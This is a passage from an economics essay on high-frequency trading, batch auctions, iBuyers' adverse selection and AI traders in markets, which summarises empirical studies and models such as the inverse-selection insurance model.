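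In the five-firm example, the owner of the $100.10 offer would have until the end of the interval to cancel it, and arriving five microseconds after a rival would no longer matter. Even if the owner missed the deadline, the four other firms would have to compete for the share on price instead of speed. Their bids would push the price close to the share's $101 value, so the owner would lose little or nothing. Firms could still race to act on news that arrived in the last few microseconds of an interval, but very little news would arrive then.

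In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also said they expected batching to bring more orders to the market, which would make sudden, brief price collapses less likely. They argued that continuous trading implicitly assumes infinitely fast computers.

The benefits of batch auctions depend on several fast traders competing in the same auction. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2016), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, show that when auctions are very frequent, a fast trader is more likely to arrive alone. With no rival bidding, that trader can buy at the out-of-date price and keep the gain. In their model, faster trading improves a batch market by bringing more rivals into each auction, but harms a continuous one. An exchange that chose a very short interval between auctions to please impatient customers could therefore lose much of the benefit.

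Batching also doesn't stop traders from profiting from private information, since the insider in Kyle's model profits even when all orders trade together at one price. If the London figures are typical, batching would leave most of the price impact in place.

Exchanges may not want the change either. According to a summary of a talk by Budish, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would make its own fastest connections less valuable.

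There is little evidence from actual batch markets. When Aldrich and Lopez (2019) set out to compare batch and continuous trading in laboratory experiments, they wrote that no scientific evidence existed on their relative performance. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from matching orders in batches every five seconds to continuous trading, the opposite of the change Budish and his co-authors recommend.

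The move shows that an exchange with long experience of batching was willing to give it up, but it is a poor test of the proposal. Five seconds is fifty times as long as a tenth of a second, and long enough for a person to notice. The switch also came during the market turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when spreads and trading volumes were changing around the world, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after would not separate the effect of the switch from that of the turmoil.

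A speed bump is a smaller change, because trading stays continuous and the exchange only delays some or all incoming messages by a fixed amount. Delaying buy orders and cancellations equally leaves the race unchanged. An asymmetric speed bump delays only the orders that would trade against an existing quote. A one-millisecond delay of this kind would give the owner in the example a head start to cancel that is about a hundred times the usual winning margin in London.

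The consultancy Greenwich argues that asymmetric speed bumps let market makers offer better prices and let firms post quotes without spending millions of dollars on speed. It also says that experience in the US and Canada has shown no harm to overall market quality. But the market maker's head start works against everyone, including a saver whose order has nothing to do with the news. If the price moves while the order is waiting, the market maker can withdraw its quote, and the saver gets a worse price than the one on the screen. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed-bump proposals that exchanges made between 2015 and 2019, and note that regulators worldwide have no broad consensus on how to handle latency arbitrage.

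## Whether ordinary investors lost or gained from high-frequency trading

The five firms in the sniping example took 90 cents from nine investors, compared with a market where nobody can snipe. Investors never had such a market. Before automation, they traded through clerks and human market makers, who were slow and charged for their work. Whether automation helped investors depends on the total cost of a trade with and without it. The spread already includes the cost of latency arbitrage, so if automation narrowed spreads, small investors gained, even if a better-designed exchange could have saved them more.

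*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) quotes the view of Warren Buffett, the chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, that fast traders had made "big orders" more costly while small investors had "never had it so good". Someone who wants 50 shares can usually buy them all at the quoted price, so the spread is nearly the whole cost of trading. A pension fund that wants $2 million worth would quickly use up the shares offered at that price, so it buys in pieces over several hours, and its cost depends mostly on how far the price climbs before it finishes.

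### Small investors

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best available prices by hand and barely kept up. Between January and May of that year, the exchange introduced software that published a new quote whenever the best price changed, starting with six large stocks and adding the rest in stages. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used this staged introduction to compare stocks that already had automated quotes with stocks that did not yet have them. The comparison covered 1,082 stocks and removed the effects of market-wide changes, such as that spring's rise in share prices.

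Automated quotes gave trading programs faster feedback, and electronic messages in the most active stocks increased by about 50%. Among the largest fifth of companies, the effective half-spread, which uses the prices investors actually paid, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade that cost about $3.60 to make. Savings in the next two fifths were slightly larger, at 21 and 23 cents. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect for the smallest companies, but most of those switched to automated quotes on the final day, which left little to compare them with.

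The number of shares on offer at the best price also fell, so a narrower spread might not have lowered the cost of larger orders. Hendershott and colleagues calculate that a 10% narrower spread came with about 4% fewer shares on offer. An investor whose order matched the number of shares previously on offer would have paid a 10% narrower spread on 96% of the order, and would have lost overall only if the spread on the remaining 4% had more than tripled.

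Market makers' revenue per trade rose at the same time, which surprised the researchers. For example, if the half-spread falls from 4 basis points to 3.8 while market makers' losses to better-informed traders fall from 3 to 2, the customer pays less, yet market makers keep 1.8 basis points instead of 1. Hendershott and colleagues think that programs avoided losses by updating their quotes before anyone could exploit them, and that the first programs kept some of the benefit because they had few rivals.

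A Canadian rule change later provided a test in the opposite direction. On April 1, 2012, the regulator of Canada's stock markets began charging traders about two hundredths of a cent for every message they sent, including cancellations. The fee was small, but fast market makers send dozens of orders for each one that trades, and nobody knew in advance how large the bill would be. Total messages fell by about 30% within a month. If these fast traders had been raising small investors' trading costs, those costs should then have fallen.

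Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that spreads across the market widened by 9%. Small investors' costs did not change when they used market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, but they did worse with limit orders, which wait in the market at a price the investor chooses. In a revised version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, market-wide spreads widened by 13% and small investors' effective spreads by 9%. Korajczyk and Murphy give the revised increase for small investors as 0.9 basis points, or 90 cents on a $10,000 trade.

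The change between versions leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but neither version found that small investors benefited from less high-frequency trading. Canadian brokers had to send small investors' orders to public markets, so the results cover the prices those investors got. Together with the New York evidence, the results suggest that automation made small trades cheaper, typically by less than a dollar per $10,000.

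### How a large order gives itself away

The average large trade in Korajczyk and Murphy's Canadian data was worth about $720,000, and the institution completed it through 118 smaller trades over three hours. Splitting an order this way helps hide it, as in Kyle's model, but the smaller trades are all buys or all sells, so over many trades they form a pattern.

Suppose that on one day in ten, a large investor is quietly buying a certain share, and that 60% of trades on such days are purchases instead of the usual 50%. Each purchase multiplies the odds of a hidden buyer by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each sale multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After ten trades, six of them purchases, a trading program would put the chance of a hidden buyer at only 12%, barely above the initial 10%. If 60% of trades continue to be purchases, the chance is 45% after 100 trades and 86% after 200.

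A lead of a few microseconds does little to speed up this kind of detection, which depends on watching the market over time and processing a lot of data, most of it visible to anyone who pays for a market feed. Korajczyk and Murphy found that three public signals helped to predict large institutional trades: recent price changes, an imbalance between purchases and sales, and a similar imbalance among orders waiting to trade. Fast traders' own trades followed these predictions closely. An institution can make its order harder to spot by trading more slowly, but then news may move the price before it finishes.

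A fast firm that suspects a large buyer is in the market can sell to that buyer at a slightly raised price, as a market maker would. If it thinks the buyer has to trade at any price, it can instead buy first, push the price up and sell to the buyer later. If it thinks the buyer has good information, it can buy alongside the buyer and hold the shares until the price reflects that information, a strategy economists call back-running.

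### What detection costs an institution

*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) combines public records of trading by ten large high-frequency trading firms with private records from two mutual funds, a pension fund and a sovereign wealth fund. The data cover 5,136 orders in Sweden's 30 leading stocks from 2011 to early 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took a little over four hours to complete.

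When an institution was buying, the fast firms as a group sold at first. After about seven hours of trading they started buying, and if the order was still running after 20 hours, they had built up a position of about $300,000 on the institution's side. Only about one in six purchases lasted long enough for this to happen. The pattern was similar when an institution was selling, though the first stage was weaker. The fast firms mostly joined orders that turned out to be well informed, judging by the price a day after the order ended. That fits back-running better than an attack on someone forced to trade.

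Van Kervel and Menkveld also looked at periods with similar prices and volumes in which none of the four institutions was trading. The fast firms traded against price movements then too, but they mostly did not switch to trading with them, so the switch seems to be a response to the institutions' orders. The institutions apparently noticed the switch, because they cut their trading rate by about half after it.

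The average order cost the institution $4,294, measured as the difference between the market price when the order started and the prices the institution got (known as implementation shortfall). Orders that the fast firms joined one standard deviation more heavily cost about $4,500 more, roughly doubling the cost. The fast firms' gross profit on such orders was only about $850 higher. Even if their detection of the orders caused the whole increase in cost, their extra profit was less than a fifth of it. Banks' trading desks or hedge funds may have joined in too, and anyone selling while an institution was buying got a better price.

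Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that detection caused all of it, since an order that moves the price a lot is also easier to detect. They add that human brokers could exploit large orders long before HFT, because they handled their clients' orders. Rules forbade brokers to trade on that knowledge but were hard to enforce. Such exploitation could even be less common now.

Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million trades of at least $100,000 in 181 Canadian stocks and found a less distinct switch from selling to buying by market makers. A market maker that has just sold shares to an institution usually wants to buy them back, to avoid losing money if the price rises. If the institution is still buying, the two compete for the same shares. Fast market makers reversed about 32% of a typical position every 15 minutes while an institution was trading, compared with 22% at other times.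 Korajczyk and Murphy attribute a third of the reversal during institutional trades to information inferred from the order, and the rest to routine risk management, which raises the institution's costs whether or not anyone has detected the order.

The April 2012 message fee allowed a firmer test of cause and effect. After the fee began, wider spreads added about 3 basis points to institutions' cost per trade, but the extra cost of trading in larger sizes fell by about 15%. The table applies these two estimates to trades of different sizes.

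| Size of trade | Change in cost after the fee | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3.0 basis points higher | $30 more |
| $500,000 | 1.4 basis points higher | $71 more |
| $2.1 million | None | None |
| $10 million | 1.5 basis points lower | About $1,500 less |

Trades above the break-even size of $2.1 million made up 7% of institutional trades but 45% of their total value. By this estimate, fast traders' ability to revise their orders cheaply had been helping most institutional trades and hurting the largest ones.

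Skilled investors benefited most from the fee. The extra cost of trading in large size fell by 28% for institutions whose past trades had been the most profitable, while the effect for other institutions was small and uncertain. In a companion article, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), Korajczyk and Murphy conclude that the fee increased the subsidy that uninformed traders pay to informed ones. Fast market makers had apparently been reducing that subsidy by protecting themselves better against informed institutions, and small investors got part of the benefit.

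If fast traders take part of the profit from institutions' research, institutions have less reason to pay for it, as the Grossman–Stiglitz model implies, and prices could become less accurate over the years. Van Kervel and Menkveld raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Why the studies disagree

*High-Frequency Trading and the Execution Costs of Institutional Investors* (Brogaard, Hendershott and colleagues, 2014) examined four upgrades that made the London Stock Exchange's trading system faster between 2007 and 2010. HFT activity in the 250 largest UK stocks rose after two of them, but institutions' trading costs did not measurably change in the weeks around any of the four. Those costs had been falling since 2003, except during the financial crisis.

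This is weak evidence that HFT is harmless to institutions. The median trade in the data cost 11.3 basis points, but a quarter of trades cost less than 0.4 and another quarter more than 27.8. With that much variation, an effect of one or two basis points, like the one in Canada, would be very hard to see. Brogaard and colleagues say that small changes in cost are difficult to detect, and that the increases in HFT were fairly small in a market that already had plenty of it.

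The two studies of the Canadian fee seem to conflict more directly, but both can be true. In the revised version of their study, Malinova and colleagues found that costs rose by almost 29% for institutional trades that used market orders, while Korajczyk and Murphy found that the largest trades became cheaper. An average over all institutional trades mostly reflects trades below the break-even size, and when Korajczyk and Murphy ignored trade size, their results agreed with the other study.

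The results also depend on which fast traders a study removes or adds. When rain between Chicago and New York took away the lead of the few firms with microwave links, trading costs went down. The fee fell mainly on market makers, because they have to keep revising their quotes, whereas a sniper can profit from a single message. It discouraged firms from keeping their quotes up to date, and the cost of most trades went up. A statement that HFT raises or lowers costs therefore means little unless it specifies the strategy.

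The studies also looked at markets at different stages of automation. In New York in 2003, programs were replacing clerks, and the measured improvement came from all automated trading, including the software that institutions use to split their own orders. In London and Canada several years later, researchers measured the effects of small increases or decreases in HFT in markets that machines already dominated. The first firms to automate may well have brought most of the benefit, with later gains in speed mainly helping trading firms compete with each other.

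Spreads also leave out some costs. Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam (2021) found that after a trading error at an HFT market-making firm, spreads in the affected stocks returned to normal within a day, but institutions' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. The episode suggests that institutions depend on fast market makers even if they sometimes lose to them.

Investors who use limit orders face another hidden cost. According to Kwan and Philip, slower traders' limit orders have become less likely to trade. An investor whose order never trades pays no spread and so isn't counted in the average, but may later have to buy at a higher price. This affects small investors too, who in Toronto did 45% of their trading by value through limit orders. The evidence on whether those orders became more or less costly over the years is mixed.

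### Falling behind without losing money

Toronto's small investors did worse than those they traded with, but there is no clear evidence that they ended up worse off than they would have been without the faster traders. From 2006 to 2012 they persistently lost money within the trading day while institutions made profits, according to Malinova and Riordan (2013). But small investors' losses on market orders closely followed the spread and shrank over the same years, as Malinova, Park and Riordan report in *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*.

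Many people own shares only through a fund, and their position is harder to judge. Doug Clark of the broker ITG Canada, interviewed for *Faceoff* (Bruno, 2013), argued that HFT has almost no effect on someone who buys 300 shares, but that it affects small investors through mutual funds and pension plans. At the Canadian estimate of 1.5 basis points, a saver with $50,000 in a fund would lose $7.50 a year if the fund traded its full value once a year, entirely in $10 million orders. The fee reduced fast traders' orders by only about a fifth, so the full cost could be several times higher. A fund that trades in smaller amounts, however, would probably gain.

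Slower traders did best where fast firms competed for their business. In November 2011, several HFT firms began trading Canadian bond futures. *High-Frequency Trading and Institutional Trading Costs* (2020), a Bank of Canada study, found that the added competition lowered institutions' costs on individual trades and over whole orders, and found no back-running in that market. Brogaard and colleagues cite another case in which spreads halved after a single HFT firm entered a market.

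Competition made fast firms offer better prices to win trades. It did not make the slower side any faster or better informed, and it did not always reduce the fast firms' profits. Those profits declined in Toronto between 2006 and 2012, but held steady or rose in the S&P 500 futures market from 2010 to 2012. The slower side can therefore get better terms despite a lasting gap in speed and information, provided that several faster traders want its business and it can easily choose among them.

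## Where people know more than the machine

Fast trading firms profited by reacting first and by spotting patterns in other people's orders. But an institution that had researched a company still had information that the software could only infer from the institution's trades. A homeowner who knows that the basement floods has a similar advantage when an algorithm makes an offer on the house. If people often have information that the AI system they deal with lacks, adverse selection works in their favor, and the system ends up with the bad deals.

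### A market where only people have private information

In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI trader earns more than a human one. In their model, people and AI traders repeatedly trade a share of unknown value alongside noise traders. Each person receives a private signal, the share's value plus a random error, while the AI traders see only the price. Through reinforcement learning, the AI traders try out trading rules and gradually favor those that have made money. Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders end up with the same rule, the best one available to someone who knows only the price.

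In the model, naive people correctly use their own signals but ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's. Strategic people use both their own signals and the information in the price, and they also anticipate how the other traders will act.

Suppose a share usually worth about $100 is worth $120 today. People's signals average $120, but each signal is so unreliable that someone who sees only one should raise their estimate only halfway, to $110. If everyone is naive and there is no noise trading, the price settles at $110. An AI trader has learned from past prices that when the price rises by $10, the value has usually risen by $20, so it buys at $110 and gains $10 a share. The naive people trade mostly with one another because of errors in their signals, and gain nothing as a group.

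The AI trader's advantage depends on how accurate those signals are. If they were very accurate, people would push the price almost to $120 themselves and leave little profit. If they were very poor, the price would barely move and the AI trader would learn almost nothing from it. Noise trading also weakens the AI trader by making the price less informative, while people still have their own signals. Naive people therefore earn less than AI traders only when their signals are moderately accurate and noise trading is low.

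Dou and colleagues give exact limits for a market that also includes fully strategic people. Naive people are certain to earn more than AI traders if

σz > ψσv / (2γ),

where σz is the standard deviation of noise trading, σv is the standard deviation of the share's value, ψ is the number of people in the market, and γ measures how steeply trading costs rise with the size of a trade. If σz is below the same expression with only the naive people counted, AI traders earn more within a middle range of signal accuracy, but not outside it. In the case that Dou and colleagues chart, 30% of these traders are naive people, 30% are strategic people and 40% are AI. With σv and γ both set to 1, the two limits are 0.30 and 0.15.

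Fully strategic people always earn more than the AI traders. They see the same price, so they could copy the AI traders' rule, and they also have a signal. They trade less aggressively than they otherwise would, which leaves the AI traders less to exploit. However, the proof applies only to people who can follow everyone else's reasoning to any depth. Few real people could work through the harvest bet in Milgrom and Stokey's example, so the result for naive people is probably more useful.

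AI traders also reduce one another's profits. If as many AI traders as people trade the $120 share, the AI traders' buying raises the price to $115 and each gains $5 a share instead of $10. With nine AI traders for every person, the price reaches $119 and the gain is $1. Dou and colleagues prove that each AI trader's profit falls toward zero as more of them use the same rule. In this example, naive people lose the most as a group when there are as many AI traders as people, much as the transfer in the $90-or-$110 market was largest when half the traders were informed.

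Real AI traders may crowd together in a similar way. According to WatersTechnology's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*, the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez Lira found that trading strategies generated by language models were surprisingly effective but oddly correlated.

People can gain further by understanding how an algorithm learns. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) models a learning algorithm that becomes more inclined to buy a share after the share has done well. Investors who know this can use past prices to predict its trades, which is the reverse of Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding. The algorithm may still make money, because it learns to take the other side when many investors want to shed the same risk. Investors can also be better off on average, even though prices swing more.

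### When the AI has information of its own

Dou and colleagues deliberately give the AI traders no private signals, to isolate what a machine can achieve by learning from prices. That assumption fits a program connected only to a market feed, but not BlackRock's virtual analyst, Asimov, which reads company filings for the firm's fund managers, or a dealership's agent with access to repair records and loan balances.

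Without that assumption, the argument that strategic people always win fails, because it requires them to know everything the AI trader knows and something more. If the AI has read 10,000 filings and the person has visited one factory, each knows something the other does not, and the result depends on whose information matters more for the price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, did give AI traders private information in the simulations where cautious trading let them keep more of the profit.

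People's advantage therefore lies in information that nobody has yet turned into data. This advantage is hard to measure on the stock market. The housing market provides better evidence, because companies have used algorithms to buy thousands of homes, often from owners who had lived in them for years.

### Selling a house to an algorithm

Instant buyers, or iBuyers, such as Opendoor and Offerpad use pricing algorithms to make cash offers on homes within hours and then resell the homes. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied sales in five US housing markets from 2013 to 2018. In Phoenix, iBuyers' share of sales grew from less than 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018.

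An iBuyer has far more data on prices than any homeowner. But its algorithm won't detect noisy neighbors or a strange smell in the basement, as noted in a broadcast carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2021). Suppose ten houses look identical in the data. Eight are worth $250,000, and two have hidden faults that cut their value to $235,000. The average is $247,000, so an iBuyer that bought all ten at that price would break even before its other costs. But if four owners of sound houses decline, the remaining six are worth only $245,000 on average, and the iBuyer loses an average of $2,000 on each. If it lowers its offer to $245,000, more owners of sound houses will decline.

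iBuyers behaved as if they knew about this danger. Buchak and colleagues found that they bought no houses at all in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price houses they did buy. A house's recorded features, together with its location and the date of sale, explained more than 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved, compared with 68% in other sales. Other buyers were apparently using information that the records lacked.

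Tomasz Piskorski, who worked on the study, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% can attract enough problem houses to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. On a $250,000 house, that is about $12,500.

Yet sellers as a group accepted about 3.6% less than similar houses nearby fetched, or roughly $9,000, and paid fees at least as high as a real estate agent's. In return, they avoided a wait that averaged about 90 days. In the model that Buchak and colleagues fitted to the data, almost all of these sales come from people in a hurry. Someone with a sound house and a new job in another city cannot quickly prove that the basement is dry, so they get a lower price partly because of the faults in other people's houses. The iBuyer's position resembles that of Glosten and Milgrom's market maker. Private knowledge mainly benefits owners who have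 faults to hide, and hurried owners of sound houses pay part of the spread.

The best-known failure was that of Zillow, a property website that bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). That November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would stop buying homes and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its inventory by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for those homes than it now expected to sell them for.

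Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices, which is a problem of predicting the whole market rather than valuing individual houses. Buchak and colleagues argue that conditions were also ideal for adverse selection. In June 2021, the typical listed home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Owners of good houses could sell quickly without accepting a discount, so the people who still wanted an iBuyer's offer were more likely to have a house with problems. In a simulated market that hot, roughly 80% of the homes an iBuyer's algorithm rated as sound were flawed.

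This is only an interpretation, because the study's data end before 2021 and Buchak and colleagues decline to guess why Zillow kept expanding. Other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases late that year. Whatever the reason, many homeowners got more from Zillow than their houses were worth to it, and Zillow, the side with the algorithm, stopped buying houses.

iBuyers were still struggling in 2026. Opendoor's revenue in the second quarter was $883 million, 43.7% less than a year earlier, and it made an operating loss, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Johansen (2026), in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that Offerpad reduced its purchases when mortgage rates rose.

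Sellers' private knowledge causes only part of this trouble. An iBuyer's houses also stand empty until it resells them, and a leak can go unnoticed. In the model, iBuyers' market share would rise from 5% to about 14% if they could rent the houses out in the meantime, but even perfect technology would raise it only to about 20%. Buchak and colleagues note that cars are more alike, easier to price and easier to move than houses, which may explain why car dealers have long been common. So a car owner's private knowledge probably offers less protection than a homeowner's.

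### Moving to what the data miss

Professional investors who relied on their own judgment found another way to deal with algorithms. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) studies counties in Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas that digitized their paper housing records at different times. Valuation algorithms need machine-readable data, so each conversion made algorithmic investing cheaper in that county and left the others unchanged.

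After a county converted its records, investors who used algorithms came to make about 2% of all home purchases and 20% of purchases by investors. The other investors bought about as many houses as before but shifted toward houses that were hard to value from the records. A person who visits a house can judge the bathroom tiles or how much sun the yard gets, neither of which appears in a county database. Prices of the hard-to-value houses rose by 4%, even though algorithmic investors bought few of them.

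Algorithmic investors could also profit from human buyers' tendency to pay less for minority-owned homes. Before the change, these homes sold for 5.8% less than similar homes owned by White sellers in the same neighborhood. Algorithmic investors bought a disproportionate number of them, and Raymond found no sign that they earned less on these purchases, which suggests that hidden faults did not explain the lower prices. The gap narrowed to 3.2%, mostly because other buyers also began to pay more. Across all sales, prices rose 5% for minority-owned homes and 2% for White-owned homes. These sellers benefited when better-equipped buyers entered the market, though later buyers had to pay more. Prices dipped slightly in the first year, and Raymond thinks this may be because the first algorithmic investors faced little competition.

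The evidence comes from the early 2010s, and the part of the market that algorithms cannot value well has probably shrunk since then. Raymond notes that language models and new sources of data have made prediction tools much more capable. For one of its checks, the study used software to convert interior and exterior photographs of houses into data. An AI agent may be able to judge bathroom tiles from a video, without a visit.

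More data helps less when it comes from the other party to a deal. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, point out that iBuyers rely on what sellers report about their homes because a quick sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection. An owner can leave a bad smell out of the description and keep damp out of the photos. People's most durable advantage may therefore be control over what information the machine receives, but a buyer can require an inspection or offer less to anyone who refuses one.

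### People and robots in the same market

In a laboratory market, researchers can give people and machines the same information and see who earns more. Das and colleagues did this at IBM in 2001 by letting people trade against software agents in a simple auction. The agents consistently made larger gains, even though the software of the time could not learn anything about the world outside the auction.

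A later survey of such experiments, *Trading robots and financial markets trading solutions*, finds that people generally earn slightly less than robots, except when the robots are slow or the market is unstable. These exceptions suggest that much of the robots' advantage comes from speed in routine conditions.

People in a market can also use robots to trade for them. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) ran trading sessions with 137 participants at two universities in Melbourne. Participants traded a share that paid a random dividend in each of 15 periods and then became worthless. In 13 of the 17 sessions, they could launch simple robots that bought or sold at a price the participant had chosen, while still trading by hand.

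Using robots did not raise earnings by itself. Participants who launched more robots earned more, but those who left a larger share of their trading to robots earned less, so the best results came from combining robots with manual trading. Everyone knew the odds of each dividend, so people knew nothing about the share that a robot's settings could not reflect. But they could notice when a robot's fixed price no longer suited the market.

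The result is weaker than it sounds, because people who know when to launch a robot may simply be better traders, as Asparouhova and colleagues suggest. The analysis also explained only about 9% of the differences in earnings. Unlike current AI agents, the robots could not learn or adjust their own prices.

### Tests of language-model traders

Language models can read news, company reports and price charts, so they come closer than earlier robots to having signals of their own. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues let agents built on ten families of models trade on the live currency market under identical conditions. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns, GPT and GLM had roughly broken even, and Claude, DeepSeek and MiniMax had substantial losses. Models that traded more often did not necessarily earn more.

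Six weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. Suppose ten traders have no skill, and their returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year. After six weeks, chance alone would typically leave the best up about 5% and the worst down about 5%. The test also compares the models with one another rather than with people. But it does show that access to a leading model does not guarantee a profit over a few weeks.

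Language models are also at a disadvantage in fast markets because they take time to think. In *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on leading models in a real-time market simulator. The agents had to decide which tenders (offers to trade a block of shares at a set price) to accept, then close out the resulting positions. The researchers varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the market moved.

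More reasoning led to better choices of tenders, but the market kept moving while the agents reasoned. Agents were left with unsold shares and tried to accept expired tenders. They became competitive with a conventional trading algorithm when the researchers used the language model only to judge tenders, gave it precomputed figures and left the selling to ordinary code. The delay would hardly matter for an offer on a car or a house, which usually stands for days.

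## When a firm's AI can predict its customers and workers

A homeowner who keeps quiet about a damp basement has information that the buyer's algorithm lacks. But when the information is about a person, the firm may have the advantage. A man may know how much he drinks and that his father had heart disease, but not how much the combination raises his risk. An insurer can estimate that from millions of other people's records.

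In classical adverse selection, customers know their own risk better than the insurer does. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models the reverse, in which the firm can predict a customer's risk better than the customer can.

### What an insurer's offers reveal

Each customer in the model has a disciplined or indulgent lifestyle and may also have a physical vulnerability. Customers know their own lifestyle, but the insurer cannot verify it, and neither side can observe the vulnerability. Only the insurer knows how the two traits correlate across the population. If vulnerability is common enough among disciplined people, they cost more to insure than indulgent people despite their better habits. Customers therefore cannot tell whether their lifestyle predicts higher or lower medical bills.

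Suppose half the customers are disciplined and half are indulgent. One group has expected bills of $900 a year and the other $1,100, but customers think each group is equally likely to be the expensive one. To avoid risk, each customer would pay $200 more than their expected bills for full coverage, or $150 more than the expected payout for half coverage.

If the insurer hides what it knows, everyone expects bills of $1,000 and will pay $1,200 for full coverage. The insurer sells it to everyone at that price and makes an average profit of $200 per customer. Higher-risk people pay $100 less than the coverage is worth to them, and lower-risk people unknowingly pay $100 more.

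The insurer could instead tailor its policies to the two groups, but customers could then tell from the menu which group is riskier. The insurer also could not offer lower-risk people full coverage for $1,100, because everyone would claim to be one of them. Its most profitable menu is full coverage for $1,200 and half coverage for $600. Higher-risk people buy the full policy and gain $100, while lower-risk people buy the half policy and break even. The insurer's average profit falls to $125, so it prefers to hide the correlation.

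Hiding the correlation works this well only because customers start with no idea which group is riskier. If they already suspect the indulgent group, silence alone will not remove the suspicion. Brunnermeier and colleagues prove that the insurer should then disclose the correlation whenever it is strong enough to make indulgent people much the riskier group, and otherwise sell everyone the same policy. Customers who hear nothing can then rule out the strongest correlations, which leaves them thinking the groups are equally risky.

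This strategy requires the insurer to commit in advance to what it will disclose. In related work, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that an insurer that cannot commit gains much less from its knowledge, but only if customers draw perfect conclusions from its offers.

### Customers who do not draw the right conclusion

Rational customers ask what the insurer's menu implies about their own risk, much as Ann reasons in the harvest bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues also consider naive customers, who keep their original beliefs after seeing the menu, and gullible customers, who believe whatever the insurer tells them.

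An insurer can profit most from gullible customers by telling each group the opposite of the truth. In the example, lower-risk people then expect bills of $1,100 and will pay $1,800 for a policy that covers one and a half times their bills. The policy costs the insurer $1,350 and would be worth $1,500 to these customers if they knew their true risk. Higher-risk people believe they are safe and buy nothing. Real policies rarely pay out more than the loss, so this case is extreme.

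| Average per customer | Insurer's profit | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational customers, correlation hidden | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Rational customers, correlation disclosed | $125 | $50 | $175 |
| Gullible customers, told the opposite | $225 | −$150 | $75 |

Naive customers are harder to exploit because the insurer cannot change their minds. It profits when their beliefs happen to be wrong in its favor, for example when indulgent people overestimate their risk and buy generous coverage. If they underestimate their risk, they won't pay much for coverage. On average, the insurer still earns more than an insurer without the data.

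These cases suggest a way to test for inverse selection in insurance records. If customers fail to draw conclusions from the menu of policies, the people with the most generous coverage should be the least likely to claim, whereas in classical adverse selection they are the most likely to.

Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026), in *Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection*, examine two remedies for rational customers. One is a rule that forces the insurer to publish the correlation. As in the table, customers gain but the insurer loses more, and total surplus falls by $25 because lower-risk people end up with only half coverage.

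The other remedy is competition from an insurer without the data. The informed insurer has to offer customers at least as good a deal as its rival. Its profit falls, customers gain and, under a condition that limits how good the rival's deal is, total surplus rises. The informed insurer tells customers less about their own risk than before, but it sells full coverage to more people.

### When one side cannot follow the other's reasoning

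A rational customer can infer something from the insurer's menu only by understanding how insurers design menus. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) asks what happens when that kind of understanding breaks down. He calls understanding asymmetric when one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads the first.

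Under asymmetric understanding, an AI agent may act on patterns that nobody can translate into human concepts, so sharing its data or even its calculations would not be enough for people to understand them. This differs from having more facts. Two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision because they have seen different data, but each knows what the other means by a rate increase, and sharing the data would narrow the gap between them.

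Brunnermeier's main example is the second game of a Go match in March 2016 between AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Both players could see the whole board and knew the rules. Yet AlphaGo's 37th move looked so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, and it later helped AlphaGo win. Once the commentators understood the move's logic, the asymmetry between them and AlphaGo disappeared.

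A system can be hard to explain without putting anyone at a disadvantage. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained how it works. They could rely on it because a drug does not change its behavior in response to the patient, whereas an AI agent that sets prices can adjust them in response to the customer. Also, not every opaque system can predict people. An erratic program cannot, and when two AI traders cannot predict each other, neither has an informational advantage.

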